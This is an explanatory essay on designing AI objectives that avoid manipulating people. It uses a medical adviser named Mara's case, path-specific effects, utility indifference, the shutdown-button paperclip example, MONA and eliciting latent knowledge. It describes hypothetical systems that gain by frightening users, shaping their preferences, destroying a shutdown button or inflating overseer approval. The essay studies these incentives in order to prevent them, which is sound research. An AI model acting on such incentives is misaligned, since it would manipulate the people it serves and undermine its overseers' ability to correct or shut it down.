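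One could judge the adviser forever by the standards of his first day, which would stop the drift but also stop improvement. Doctors once commonly thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and a system tied to the norms of that time would still be hiding it. The alternative is to give the adviser no credit for recoveries he brings about through changes in what patients want or what his colleagues will accept, so that he gains nothing from the drift.

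## Writing the preference as an objective that ignores some causal paths

An adviser who gets no credit for changing Mara's mind can still get credit for everything else he does for her. Farquhar and colleagues worked out how to give an AI system an objective of this kind. The designer has to:

1. Draw a causal influence diagram of the system's action, the things it affects and the reward.
2. Mark the delicate state, meaning any part of the world that is hard to score and easy to harm by deliberate influence.
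3. Cut every path from the action to the delicate state.
4. Choose a default action and fill in the value that the delicate state would have had under it.
5. Have the system maximise the reward it would get if the delicate state had that value.

In Mara's case, the delicate state is her beliefs and wishes about the two treatments. It would be hard to say exactly how much she ought to fear treatment B, and the frightening story would easily push her fear too high. If the default action is silence, the adviser has to choose as though her beliefs and wishes will be what they would have been had he said nothing. He may still know that the story would sway her, because the cut exists only in the calculation of his score and his words can still influence her.

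### What an ordinary adviser stands to gain

Suppose the average recovery score is 80 on treatment A and 60 on treatment B, and that Mara picks A with probability 0.3 if the adviser leaves her alone. Her expected recovery is then 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66. The adviser has three alternatives to silence. He can quietly arrange a home nurse, who would raise recovery on B to 70 and Mara's expected recovery to 73. He can explain the trial honestly, which would raise her chance of picking A to 0.7 and her expected recovery to 74. Or he can tell the frightening story, which would raise her chance of picking A to 0.9 and her expected recovery to 78. If he cares only about recovery, he'll tell the story.

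Everitt and colleagues say that an agent in this position has an instrumental control incentive over Mara's beliefs. An agent has this incentive over a variable when it would benefit from controlling the variable and its decision can affect it. Mara's temperament meets only the first condition. The adviser might do better if she had always been easier to scare, but he can't change that.

Formally, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some decision *d* makes

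E[U(X_*d*) | *o*] ≠ E[U | *o*]

Here E is an average over everything the agent is uncertain about, U is its total utility, and *o* is what it knows when it acts. X_*d* is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen *d*, and U(X_*d*) is the utility when X takes that value but the agent otherwise follows its optimal policy. The adviser's optimal policy is to tell the story, which makes the right-hand side 78. The left-hand side is 66, the expected utility if he told the story but Mara's beliefs were what they would have been had he stayed silent. The two sides differ, so he has the incentive.

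One can often rule out such an incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_*d* is the same for every *d*. If no path leads from X to utility, then changing X doesn't affect U. Either way the two sides are equal. They prove the converse by showing how to choose rules for the variables on any such path so that the two sides differ.

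"Admits" means only that the structure of the diagram allows the incentive. The path would still exist if A and B led to equally good recoveries, but the adviser would gain nothing by changing Mara's choice. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is or establish whether it is objectionable. For example, the adviser also has an incentive to influence the quality of Mara's care, which she presumably wants him to have.

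### Counting an effect along some paths only

Farquhar and colleagues borrowed a definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to keep the incentive over care and remove the one over beliefs. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) discusses a contraceptive pill that researchers suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy can also cause clots, so the pill prevents some clots by preventing pregnancies. Measuring the pill's direct effect on clotting requires excluding that second route.

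There is more than one way to leave a route out. In another of Pearl's examples, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. To find the drug's direct effect, we could fix everybody's aspirin at the same dose, which gives what Pearl calls a controlled effect. Or we could fix each patient's aspirin at whatever she would have taken without the drug, which gives a natural effect. The results can differ. If a patient takes aspirin only when she is on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin, the drug has no natural direct effect on her, but it has a controlled one at any effective dose of aspirin. (James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined the natural version in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).)

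The nurse's effect on Mara's recovery also depends on how we set Mara's choice. The nurse adds nothing if we fix the choice at A and 10 points if we fix it at B. If we let Mara choose as she would have if the adviser had said nothing, the nurse adds 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The adviser's objective uses this last quantity, the natural effect, because the aim is to respect the choice Mara would have made, not one the designer picked for her.

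Pearl extended this to any set of paths. Let *f* be the rule for a variable V. Write *p* for the direct causes whose arrows into V we want to keep, *q* for those whose arrows we want to cut, and *ε* for the background factors. Then we replace

V = *f*(*p*, *q*, *ε*) with V = *f*(*p*, *q̄*, *ε*)

where *q̄* is the value *q* would have had under the default action. The path-specific effect of an action is the difference it makes to the outcome, compared with the default, once we have changed all the rules in this way.

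For Mara, let *a* be the adviser's action and *ā* the default, silence. Let Z be her beliefs and wishes, C her choice, Q the quality of her care and U her recovery. Leaving out the background factors, the original rules are:

Z = *f*_Z(*a*), C = *f*_C(Z), Q = *f*_Q(*a*), U = *f*_U(C, Q)

We cut the arrow from the action to her beliefs by changing the first rule to Z = *f*_Z(*ā*). Her choice and her recovery then follow from the beliefs she would have had anyway, while her care still depends on what the adviser actually does.

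### The adviser's new scores

Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective as the path-specific effect of an action on total utility. They prove that, apart from a constant that is the same for every action, it equals

U_(π, Z_*ā*, *a*)

This is the utility when the agent takes action *a* now and follows policy π afterwards, while the delicate state Z has the value Z_*ā* that it would have had under the default action *ā*. The agent picks the action for which the average of this quantity is highest. Mara's adviser acts only once, so we can ignore π. His scores are:

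| Action | Chance she really picks A | Real expected recovery | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.3 | 66 | 66 |
| Home nurse | 0.3 | 73 | 73 |
| Honest explanation | 0.7 | 74 | 66 |
| Frightening story | 0.9 | 78 | 66 |

He arranges the nurse. The last column doesn't use the probabilities 0.7 and 0.9, so he doesn't need to know how persuasive the story would be. His score for frightening people stays at 66 however good he gets at it.

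The honest explanation also adds nothing to his score, because it benefits Mara through the same causal path as the story, and the objective ignores that path. If spending an hour explaining lowered his score even slightly, he would prefer to say nothing, which is a poor way to respect a patient who might have liked to hear about the trial. Fixing this requires a different choice of what to protect or what to compare with.

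This objective has a further weakness if he can do several things at once. The nurse alone, the nurse with the explanation and the nurse with the story all score 73, although Mara's real expected recovery would be 73, 77 and 79 respectively. He has no reason either to add the story or to leave it out, so he may still tell it if he happens to enjoy doing so.

### Having no incentive and having no influence

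After we cut the arrow from the adviser's action to Mara's beliefs, no directed path leads from his action through her beliefs to her recovery. By the graphical criterion, he has no instrumental control incentive over her beliefs, or over her choice, which he could influence only through them. The path still exists in the real clinic, but we look for his incentives in the altered diagram because he behaves as the best possible adviser would there.

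If the adviser acts more than once, the designer has to cut more arrows. Suppose a visit from the nurse on Monday makes Mara more hopeful about B on Tuesday. Unless the designer also cuts the arrow from the visit to Tuesday's beliefs, the adviser could use the nurse to steer her. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that the filled-in value not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.

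They describe the resulting agent as one that doesn't intend to affect the delicate state, in roughly Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, though it may still do so. Suppose Mara finds out about the nurse and, now that B looks easier, picks A with probability only 0.1. Her real expected recovery falls from 73 to 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 70 = 71, but the adviser's score for arranging the nurse stays at 73. He neither sought this change of mind nor tried to avoid it. Whether such side effects are harmless depends on how stable the delicate state is, and the objective does nothing to make it stable.

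This indifference differs from wanting Mara's beliefs to stay the same. Suppose her sister, who did well on B, is about to phone. An adviser who wanted to keep Mara's beliefs constant would have a reason to intercept the call. One who only wanted to avoid influencing her himself would let the call through, but he might refuse to arrange the nurse in case Mara heard about it. An adviser with the path-specific objective would arrange the nurse and gain nothing by interfering with the call. That seems closer to how we want advisers to treat people, who often change their minds for reasons that don't concern the adviser.

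### Barging someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small artificial world where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way is slow, so it brings a reward of only 1. The short way would bring 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent has three actions:

- Take the long way, which gives 1 and ends the episode.
- Take the short way, which gives 10 and ends the episode if the person is in the river, but does nothing if the person is on the path.
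- Barge the person into the river, which gives 0.

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and collects 10. For the path-specific agent, the designers treat the person's position as the delicate state and fill in its current value, "on the path". The agent then calculates that the short way is worth 0 even if it pushes the person, so it takes the long way and collects 1.

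The path-specific agent's lower reward is the right result here, because the reward left out something the designers cared about. As a check, a second scoring of both agents included a penalty of 11 for barging, which neither agent had in its objective. The ordinary agent's total fell to 10 − 11 = −1, while the path-specific agent still had 1. In a world this simple, a designer could add the penalty to the reward, but the method is meant for delicate states where nobody knows what penalty to write.

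Farquhar and colleagues also tried a path-specific agent that takes a random action with probability 0.1 at each step. It occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. At the next step, the person's current position is "in the river", so the agent takes the short way and collects 10. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for its accidents. An agent that refused to take the short way even after an accident would have had a lower penalised score, and Farquhar and colleagues think that in many cases we want an agent to adapt as the path-specific agent did.

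It makes sense for ice cream, but I find it less comforting in the clinic. An adviser who frightened Mara by accident would treat her fear as part of the situation and plan her care around it. He would have no reason to calm her, because he gets no credit for changing her beliefs, whether the change is good or bad.

### What experiments can't reveal

The adviser's score describes a situation that never occurs, in which Mara gets the care that follows from one action and has the beliefs that follow from another. Pearl points out that measuring this directly would require testing the same people twice, once with the treatment and once without. A randomised trial can't do this because it compares two groups of different people.

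Sometimes researchers can still work out the answer from separate experiments. In Mara's case, they could leave some patients alone to find out how often they pick A, which gives the 0.3. They could then assign treatments and nurses at random to find the recovery scores of 80, 60 and 70, and combine the results. This works if the background factors that affect patients' choices are independent of those that affect their recovery. If sicker patients are more frightened and slower to recover, the researchers also have to measure how sick each patient is and adjust for it.

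*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows exactly when experiments can determine the path-specific effect that this approach uses. The obstacle is a "recanting witness", a variable that the action affects along a permitted path and that affects the outcome along both a permitted path and a cut one. Calculating the effect requires the variable's value under the action for the permitted path and its value under the default for the cut path. If there is such a variable, no set of experiments can determine the effect in general. If there isn't, and the background factors for different variables are independent, experiments can determine it.

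Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. We can't determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it, because pneumonia is a recanting witness. It affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because in their diagram headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

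We can adapt their proof to a hospital. A nurse may visit patients on Wednesday evening, and the visit affects how they sleep. Patients who sleep badly ask for an operation the next day, but the operation succeeds only in patients who slept well, and nobody recovers without it. Each of two wards has three equally common types of patient:

| Type of patient | Ward 1, without visit → with visit | Ward 2, without visit → with visit |
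|---|---|---|
| First | Sleeps well → sleeps badly | Sleeps badly → sleeps badly |
| Second | Sleeps badly → sleeps well | Sleeps badly → sleeps well |
| Third | Sleeps badly → sleeps well | Sleeps well → sleeps well |

On both wards, two thirds of patients sleep badly without a visit and one third sleep badly with one, so a trial would give the same results on each. Suppose the adviser's objective includes the visit's effect on whether operations succeed but not its effect on what patients ask for. The patients who count as recovering are then those who would have slept badly without the visit, and so asked for the operation, but who sleep well with it. They make up two thirds of patients on ward 1 and one third on ward 2. To score the visit, the adviser has to know how individual patients would sleep both with and without it, and he can't learn that from the trial.

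Almost anyone who advises a patient more than once will face this problem. An adviser's action on Monday affects the patient's health and also what she wants on Tuesday, so her health on Monday night is a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues accept that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects their objective needs. They instead compute these effects in simulation, which requires a model detailed enough to determine how each simulated person would respond under either action. Two models could fit all the experimental data equally well and still lead to different recommendations, as the two wards show.

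Avin and colleagues note that special assumptions can help, such as that every effect is linear. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) takes a more radical approach. It reformulates questions about causal routes so that they don't refer to two incompatible situations at once, and so that future randomised trials could test them. The reformulated questions are closely related to the original ones except where there is a recanting witness.

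### Earlier ways of making a system indifferent

Researchers had been trying to make AI systems ignore certain causal routes for more than a decade, mostly because they worried that a system with a goal would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which compensates a system for being shut down by giving it the reward it would have expected if it had kept running. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that calculates the compensation only once the system reaches a point where someone can switch it off. Such a system may still have a reason to avoid reaching that point.

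Jessica Taylor formalised a more general idea, which she credits to Chris Olah, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Let *d* be the mixture of actions the system really follows, *d*′ a mixture it is considering, B the channel it should ignore and C the outcome. The score of *d*′ is

v_*d*(*d*′) = E[U(C)], with B as it would be under *d* and everything else as it would be under *d*′

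The system's behaviour *d* is optimal if no *d*′ scores higher. So the filled-in value comes from what the system actually does, whereas Farquhar and colleagues would use a separate default.

This leads to odd behaviour in Taylor's main example. A system can make paperclips, and a human will press its shutdown button if it makes ten. It gets a point for each paperclip if nobody presses the button, and points for shutting down if somebody does:

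| Action | Is the button really pressed? | Score if pressed | Score if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

No single action is optimal. If the system shuts down, the human leaves the button unpressed, and making ten paperclips would have been better. If it makes ten paperclips, the human presses the button, and shutting down would have been better. The only solution is to toss a fair coin between these two actions, which the system scores at 5, but its real score is 0 however the coin lands. The objective that keeps the system from using the button also keeps it from accounting for how its own action will affect the button.

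A commenter raised a different problem. Suppose a coin toss determines whether someone will press the button, and the system sees the result before it acts. It should make a paperclip if the button will be pressed and a staple if it won't. But Taylor's formula fills in the button's state from its overall odds, 50:50, so the system ignores the coin and always makes whichever object carries the larger reward. Ideally, the system would respond to information about whether the button will be pressed without trying to influence it. Likewise, an adviser should notice that Mara has become keener on B since last week, even if he may not try to make her keener. Farquhar and colleagues' version can do this because the designer works out the filled-in value from the situation at the time of the decision, which is why their agent takes the short way when someone is already in the river.

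Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, come closer to the later method. They imagine a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later works at the bar. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses a point if it asks for identification, or if the human staff, who check 1% of the audience, find that it made a mistake. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, because even a customer who is certainly underage brings only a 1% chance of losing a point and a 99% chance of gaining one at the bar.

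Their remedy is to make the bar reward depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. That depends only on the customer's age, which the robot can't change. The robot can judge from appearance whether a customer is at least 18, and it is right two times in three. Serving someone who looks old enough is now worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point on average, and serving someone who doesn't is worth −1/3. So the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults. "Always check" is a default policy of the kind Farquhar and colleagues use. It works even though it would be a poor policy to follow, since the robot would lose a point on every customer.

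For content recommendation, Everitt and colleagues proposed freezing a model of the user's preferences and rewarding the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks it actually gets. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but showing people things they originally liked still does. The frozen model has to describe the original user, though. If the designers train it on people who have already read a long series of posts, its predictions may include the effects of the manipulation they want to prevent. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own.

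Farquhar and colleagues showed that their framework covers Taylor's proposal, the frozen model and several methods for stopping a system from tampering with its own reward. Much of the difference between these is in what the designer fills in for the part of the world that the system should leave alone.

### Recent uses

*Agent Incentives* gave researchers a quick way to check a diagram for unwanted incentives, and they still use or cite it, but it is hard to find anyone who has trained a working adviser on a path-specific objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), on long-lived personal assistants, treats the causal analysis as a description of the incentives a system already has and proposes a separate mechanism for installing new ones. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even a system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could gain by managing people's power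 to overrule it. For Clark, the clearest solution is an agent that expects human oversight to be worth keeping, since it would lose something by undermining that oversight.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", makes fuller use of Everitt and colleagues' criterion. A MONA agent looks only one step ahead, and its reward combines the immediate reward with the approval of an overseer who considers the longer term. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over present and all later states and rewards. The paper uses the criterion to prove that a MONA agent has no such incentive over anything after the present step.

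A designer can train an agent this way without deciding which parts of the world are delicate or what would have happened by default. An adviser trained this way would gain nothing from what Mara comes to want next week. He would still have a control incentive over the approval he earns now, so he might gain by making his advice look better to his supervisor than it is.

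## Choosing what to protect and what to compare with

An adviser with a path-specific objective scores each action as though Mara's mind were as some default action would have left it. The designer has to choose that default and decide how much of her mind to treat this way. When the designer chose silence as the default and protected all her beliefs and wishes, explaining things honestly did not raise the adviser's score. Other choices change the adviser's incentives, but they don't always improve them.

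### Three kinds of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to specify the protected state. Suppose Mara has three weeks to decide, and on the first day her chance of picking A is 0.3.

The simplest baseline keeps that starting state fixed. It requires only one measurement, and the error is small if Mara would hardly have changed anyway. But perhaps her sister phones and she reads a few articles, so that by the third week her chance of picking A would have been 0.6 even without the adviser. The home nurse adds 10 points only if Mara picks B, so the nurse's expected value is now 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. An adviser using the fixed baseline still applies her starting 0.7 chance of picking B, which gives 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, and might spend money on the nurse that would have helped Mara more elsewhere.

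Alternatively, the designer can write a rule for how the state tends to drift by itself. She then needs to know how patients' leanings change when nobody steers them. If the doctors at Mara's clinic have always promoted A, a rule fitted to their past patients will treat a drift towards A as natural.

Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled baseline is a default policy. The designer specifies what a trustworthy adviser would have done throughout the three weeks, simulates Mara under that policy and uses the result as the baseline. This requires a detailed model of Mara and a default that deserves trust, which silence may not. If a drug company's representative is visiting patients to promote B, an adviser whose default is silence treats whatever the representative does to Mara's mind as part of the background and gains nothing by correcting it.

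If the designer instead uses the state that the adviser's behaviour actually produces, the objective becomes the ordinary one again, and the adviser again has a reason to tell the frightening story.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the three baselines in a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw, so the system could gain clicks by shaping their tastes. The frozen baseline used the tastes that users started with. The drift rule assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more appealing at every step. The default policy used a simulation of the tastes users would have had if the system had recommended articles at random. Compared with ordinary training, all three reduced the change in users' tastes by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and the default policy did marginally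 best.

Random recommendations are a fairly harmless default for articles but would be a bad one in a clinic, because what Mara would do after hearing random medical advice would be a poor guide to the care she actually needs.

### Explanation as the default

One might try to give the adviser a reason to explain the trial by making honest explanation the default. He then scores every action as though Mara had heard the explanation and would pick A with probability 0.7. Silence, the explanation and the frightening story all score 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. The nurse scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77.

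He still has no reason to explain anything, since he gets credit for an informed patient either way. He also plans as if Mara were informed even when she isn't. If he says nothing, her real chance of picking A stays at 0.3 and the nurse is worth 7 points to her, but he values the nurse at only 3. If he could spend the same money on something worth 5 points, he would do that instead, and Mara would get neither the explanation nor the nurse.

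The designer could order the adviser to explain the trial before he optimises anything. That might work well in a clinic with a good script, but somebody has to write it, and the adviser would have no reason to adapt it to what Mara has misunderstood.

No choice of baseline can fix this, because every baseline fills in the same state of mind for all the actions being compared. An explanation can score better than silence only if some of what it changes counts toward the score.

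### Protecting wishes but not beliefs

So suppose the designer splits Mara's mind in two. Let F be her factual beliefs about the treatments, and W her wishes, such as how much she minds side effects. As before, *a* is the adviser's action and *ā* is silence. The rule for her choice becomes

C = *f*_C(F_*a*, W_*ā*)

Her beliefs now respond to what the adviser really says, while her wishes stay as they would have been if he had said nothing.

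The honest explanation works through her beliefs, so it gets full credit for raising her chance of picking A to 0.7, and scores 74. The score for the frightening story depends on how it works. If it makes her dread B without changing what she believes about it, the effect of the dread doesn't count and the story scores 66. If it falsely convinces her that B often kills people, the effect does count, because it comes through her beliefs. The story then scores 78, more than the honest explanation, so the adviser again has a reason to tell it.

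The designer therefore needs an accuracy condition as well. She could credit a change in Mara's beliefs only if it brings them closer to what the evidence supports, and otherwise fill in the beliefs Mara would have had under silence. Here are the adviser's scores under each arrangement, for a story that works by false belief:

| Action | Default is silence, whole mind protected | Default is explanation, whole mind protected | Default is silence, wishes protected | The same, with accuracy condition |
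|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 66 | 74 | 66 | 66 |
| Home nurse | 73 | 77 | 73 | 73 |
| Honest explanation | 66 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Frightening story | 66 | 74 | 78 | 66 |

The adviser chooses to explain the trial only in the last column. If he can also arrange the nurse, he does both and scores 77. The drawback is that someone has to judge which beliefs are accurate, and the method was meant for states of mind that nobody can score. That seems acceptable here, because it is much easier to say what a trial found than how frightened a patient ought to be.

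This condition doesn't rule out all manipulation. One commenter on Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* pointed out that a manipulator can probably steer people who are already mistaken about something, or who don't quite know what they want, while only making their beliefs more correct. Suppose the adviser tells Mara how well patients recovered on A and leaves out its side effects. Everything she learns is true, and her chance of picking A rises to 0.85. He scores 0.85 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 = 77, which is more than he would score by giving the full explanation.

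Saying nothing can be selective too. If the full explanation would lower Mara's probability of picking A to 0.2, explaining would score 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64. The adviser would prefer to say nothing, which scores 66.

A better condition would compare Mara's whole picture of the two treatments with the one a fair summary would have given her. But a fair summary covers the facts that matter to the person deciding, so writing one requires knowing something about her wishes. The adviser can leave out nausea if Mara doesn't mind it, but he should mention that A can make patients hoarse if she sings for a living.

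### The closed shop and the suffering pigs

Max Harms, who writes about keeping AI systems under human control, has defended a similar division between beliefs and values. In 2024 he proposed a stopgap to use until someone knows how to keep AI systems from manipulating people. The system would be penalized for any difference between the values people end up with and the values they would have had if it had done nothing. Harms conceded that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy.

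Byrnes thought the plan was worse than that, because plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only people's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake. The system could tell him that a shop was closed, and he would stop wanting to go there. What it shouldn't do is tell him "intense stories about the suffering of pigs" and thereby change how much he cares about pigs. (He made an exception for a story needed to cancel some other pressure on his values.)

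He gave another example from his own drive home. He had planned to go through a small town only because it was on the way, but an accident had closed the road, so he took a detour. Learning about the accident changed his plan but not how he judged any outcome. Byrnes accepted that his objection might have been overstated, but he still didn't know how to give the kind of AI system he studies a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

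The closed shop is an easy case, but the pigs are harder because the stories might be true. Someone who hears how pigs live on a factory farm may say afterwards that her values haven't changed, because she always cared about animals that suffer and has now learned that pigs are among them. On that description, the stories changed a belief, so the objective permits them. But if we say that she didn't care about pigs before and now does, the stories changed a value, and the objective doesn't permit them. A designer who marks W on the diagram has to decide how general a person's values are, and people seldom know this about themselves.

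Mara's case has the same ambiguity. She may know that B causes nausea in a fifth of patients without knowing what months of nausea are like. If the adviser describes it vividly and she turns against B, she has arguably learned a fact, but she also minds nausea more than she did before. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

Another commenter suggested that an AI system need only be honest when it changes someone's predictions, but should ask for her consent before it changes her preferences, even for her own good. The commenter enjoys burgers more than salads and would probably agree to have this reversed, but would want to be asked. This rule suits cases like salad, where the person understands the proposed change, but it is less reassuring for deeper changes. A further commenter observed that quite a few people agree to coaching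 or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them.

### What she would think after ideal reflection

One can instead judge an adviser's influence by where it leads a person, rather than by which part of her mind it changes. Byrnes considers a standard based on what she would eventually conclude by herself, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The adviser counsels her if he moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if he moves her away from it. This standard would permit the talk on the history of philosophy, and perhaps the pigs.

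In *Whose expected value?*, Clifton (2025) defends a related principle for belief, which he calls Ideal Reflection. It holds that our beliefs should match what we expect an ideal version of ourselves to believe. The standard is more usable because it depends on what we expect. Mara's adviser can't consult an ideal Mara, but he can estimate what she would think and act on that.

Byrnes worries that reflection may have no definite result, and that a person with infinite time to reflect might go mad. He also wonders how many people would arrive at true beliefs even in ideal conditions. He adds that an AI system that served people's idealised selves might refuse to obey the people themselves.

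The standard has a more basic problem if the aim is to respect Mara's choice. It depends on where she ends up, which an objective about routes was supposed to avoid. If she would pick A after ideal reflection, the frightening story moves her in the right direction and so counts as counsel. One could reply that the story moves only her choice towards the ideal Mara's, and moves her reasons away, since the ideal Mara would not be acting on fear. That seems right, but it makes the standard much harder to apply, because the adviser would have to predict how she would think as well as what she would choose.

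### Which changes of mind she would trust

Mara can also judge a change of mind in advance, by asking whether she would trust the opinion it would leave her with. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person always trusts her later opinions. In symbols, his reflection principle for a claim X is

P_now(X | P_later(X) = *p*) = *p*

If she learned that she would later give X a probability of *p*, she would give X that probability now. So her present probability equals the average of the probabilities she might later give X, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

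Suppose Mara thinks there is a 50% chance that A suits her better. She expects an honest account of the trial to move her to 80% if the results favour A and to 20% if they favour B. She thinks the two results are equally likely, so the average is 50%, as the principle requires. But if she knows that the adviser will frighten her about B, she expects to end up at 80% whatever the trial found. That doesn't match her present 50%, so she can't both expect his story to have this effect and trust the opinion it produces. These are Mara's expectations, and the adviser's may differ because he has read the trial and may know which way an honest account will move her.

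The principle needs exceptions. Mara shouldn't defer to her future self about what she ate yesterday, because by next year she will have forgotten. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) describes a version that handles such losses of information. Roughly, Mara should believe what her future self would believe if that self also had her current evidence. This version doesn't handle a future self who is drunk, exhausted or frightened by someone, because the problem then is how she reasons from her evidence.

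*Legitimate Deliberation* develops Abram Demski's suggestion of dividing changes of opinion into legitimate and illegitimate ones. He says that a person endorses an opinion if she would adopt it on learning of it, and he calls reasoning legitimate only if she ought to endorse it. People can endorse the wrong things, so an AI system that searched for whatever they would endorse most strongly would probably find and exploit a flaw in their judgement.

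Demski applies the same distinction to the system's trust in its own future beliefs. A system that follows van Fraassen's principle perfectly and expects its trainers to shape those beliefs will shut down today if it predicts that they will say tomorrow that it should have. But if it can talk the trainers into approving of manipulation, it will trust that approval too. Demski wants the system to discount any feedback it could get only by illegitimate means.

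He lists dozens of features that make reasoning more legitimate. For example, the argument should survive attempts to disprove it, and whoever made it should not have aimed at a particular conclusion, or should at least have tried as hard to refute that conclusion as to support it. The relevant people should also have had a chance to object. By these measures, Mara's adviser can hope that she picks A as long as he makes the case for B properly, but the frightening story does badly on nearly all of them.

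Demski hopes that a system with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would work with people to improve it, so that early mistakes would shrink. He admits that a system that avoided many forms of manipulation but missed a few could still be catastrophic. One reader replied that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, and that slightly different starting ideas could lead to quite different final ones. If so, the process might settle on an idea of legitimacy that most of us wouldn't recognise as right.

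### Asking many possible selves

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, is mainly about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. An appendix covers the problem of handling manipulation too subtle for its target to detect. Suppose someone is about to see an advertisement so persuasive that he will want to fill the world with paperclips, and nothing about it seems suspicious to him.

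The proposal is to consider all the possible versions of him, each of whom saw a different advertisement. He has no strong preference about which advertisement he sees, so he has no reason to trust one version over the rest. Nearly all of them think the paperclip outcome is bad, and the only one who disagrees is the one who saw this advertisement. Averaging their judgements therefore counts against showing the advertisement, even if nobody understands how it works or notices that it is manipulative.

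In Mara's clinic, the adviser would consider everything he might say to her and ask what the resulting versions of Mara would think of each option. The Mara who heard the frightening story may be grateful for it, but most of the others would be appalled to learn that he had considered it. The versions who judge an option must include some who didn't live through it, because otherwise he could score well by making her easy to please.

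A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who summarised the proposal with low confidence, illustrated the averaging with a person's preference between cats and dogs. Suppose an AI system has identified many experiences that would change how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. Earlier experiences have more effect than later ones, so the system could push her either way by choosing their order. If the experience at step *t* moves her by 1/2^*t* towards cats or towards dogs with equal probability, her possible future selves are spread evenly between one unit towards cats and one unit towards dogs. Their average is where she started, so the system has almost no influence on the result.

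The answer is less clear if one powerful experience would move her a full unit towards cats and no comparable experience would move her towards dogs. If half her possible selves have the experience, the average moves by 0.5. If the experience would be hard to arrange, we might think that only a tenth of them should have it, and the average moves by 0.1. If shielding her from it would take great effort, the right figure might be closer to 0.9. This leaves a lot undecided, because the result depends on how we weight the possibilities.

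*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a case where plain averaging goes wrong. In it, people slowly lose their minds in most atmospheres other than the one they are used to. An AI system that surveyed all possible atmospheres would find that staying sane was unusual, and might conclude that human reflection naturally leads to madness. Averaging could go wrong in the same way for Mara, because most of the things one could say to a sick person are confusing, irrelevant or false, and a clear account of the trial is rare.

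The suggested remedy is to give more weight to conditions like those in which people have always lived and reasoned. The appendix warns against favouring whatever would happen by default, because someone else, such as the drug company's representative, may be manipulating people by default. To deal with him, the adviser would also have to ask what the representative might have said but didn't, and it is unclear whether an AI system could answer such questions.

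The possible selves also need honest answers about the worlds they are judging. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training a system using only feedback on its behaviour cannot guarantee that it will be honest, even if the feedback is perfect. The system may instead learn to say whatever people would judge to be true. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the system's internals, or methods that usually work.

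### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some weeks afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this example to ask which request the assistant should follow, given that it can also influence what Alice wants.

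In their model, a person at step *t* is in a cognitive state θ_*t*, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can score well in one state and badly in another. An objective has to specify which θ does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices:

| Who scores each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at that step | The system gains by making her easier to please |
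| The person as she ends up | Any conversion that leaves her satisfied counts as a success |
| The person as she was at the start | Her early mistakes become permanent |
| The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her to improve on that |
| The person as she is at that step, with her development unchanged | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| The person as she is now, looking one step ahead | The system overlooks slow harms and is less capable |
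| One state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to say which state that is |
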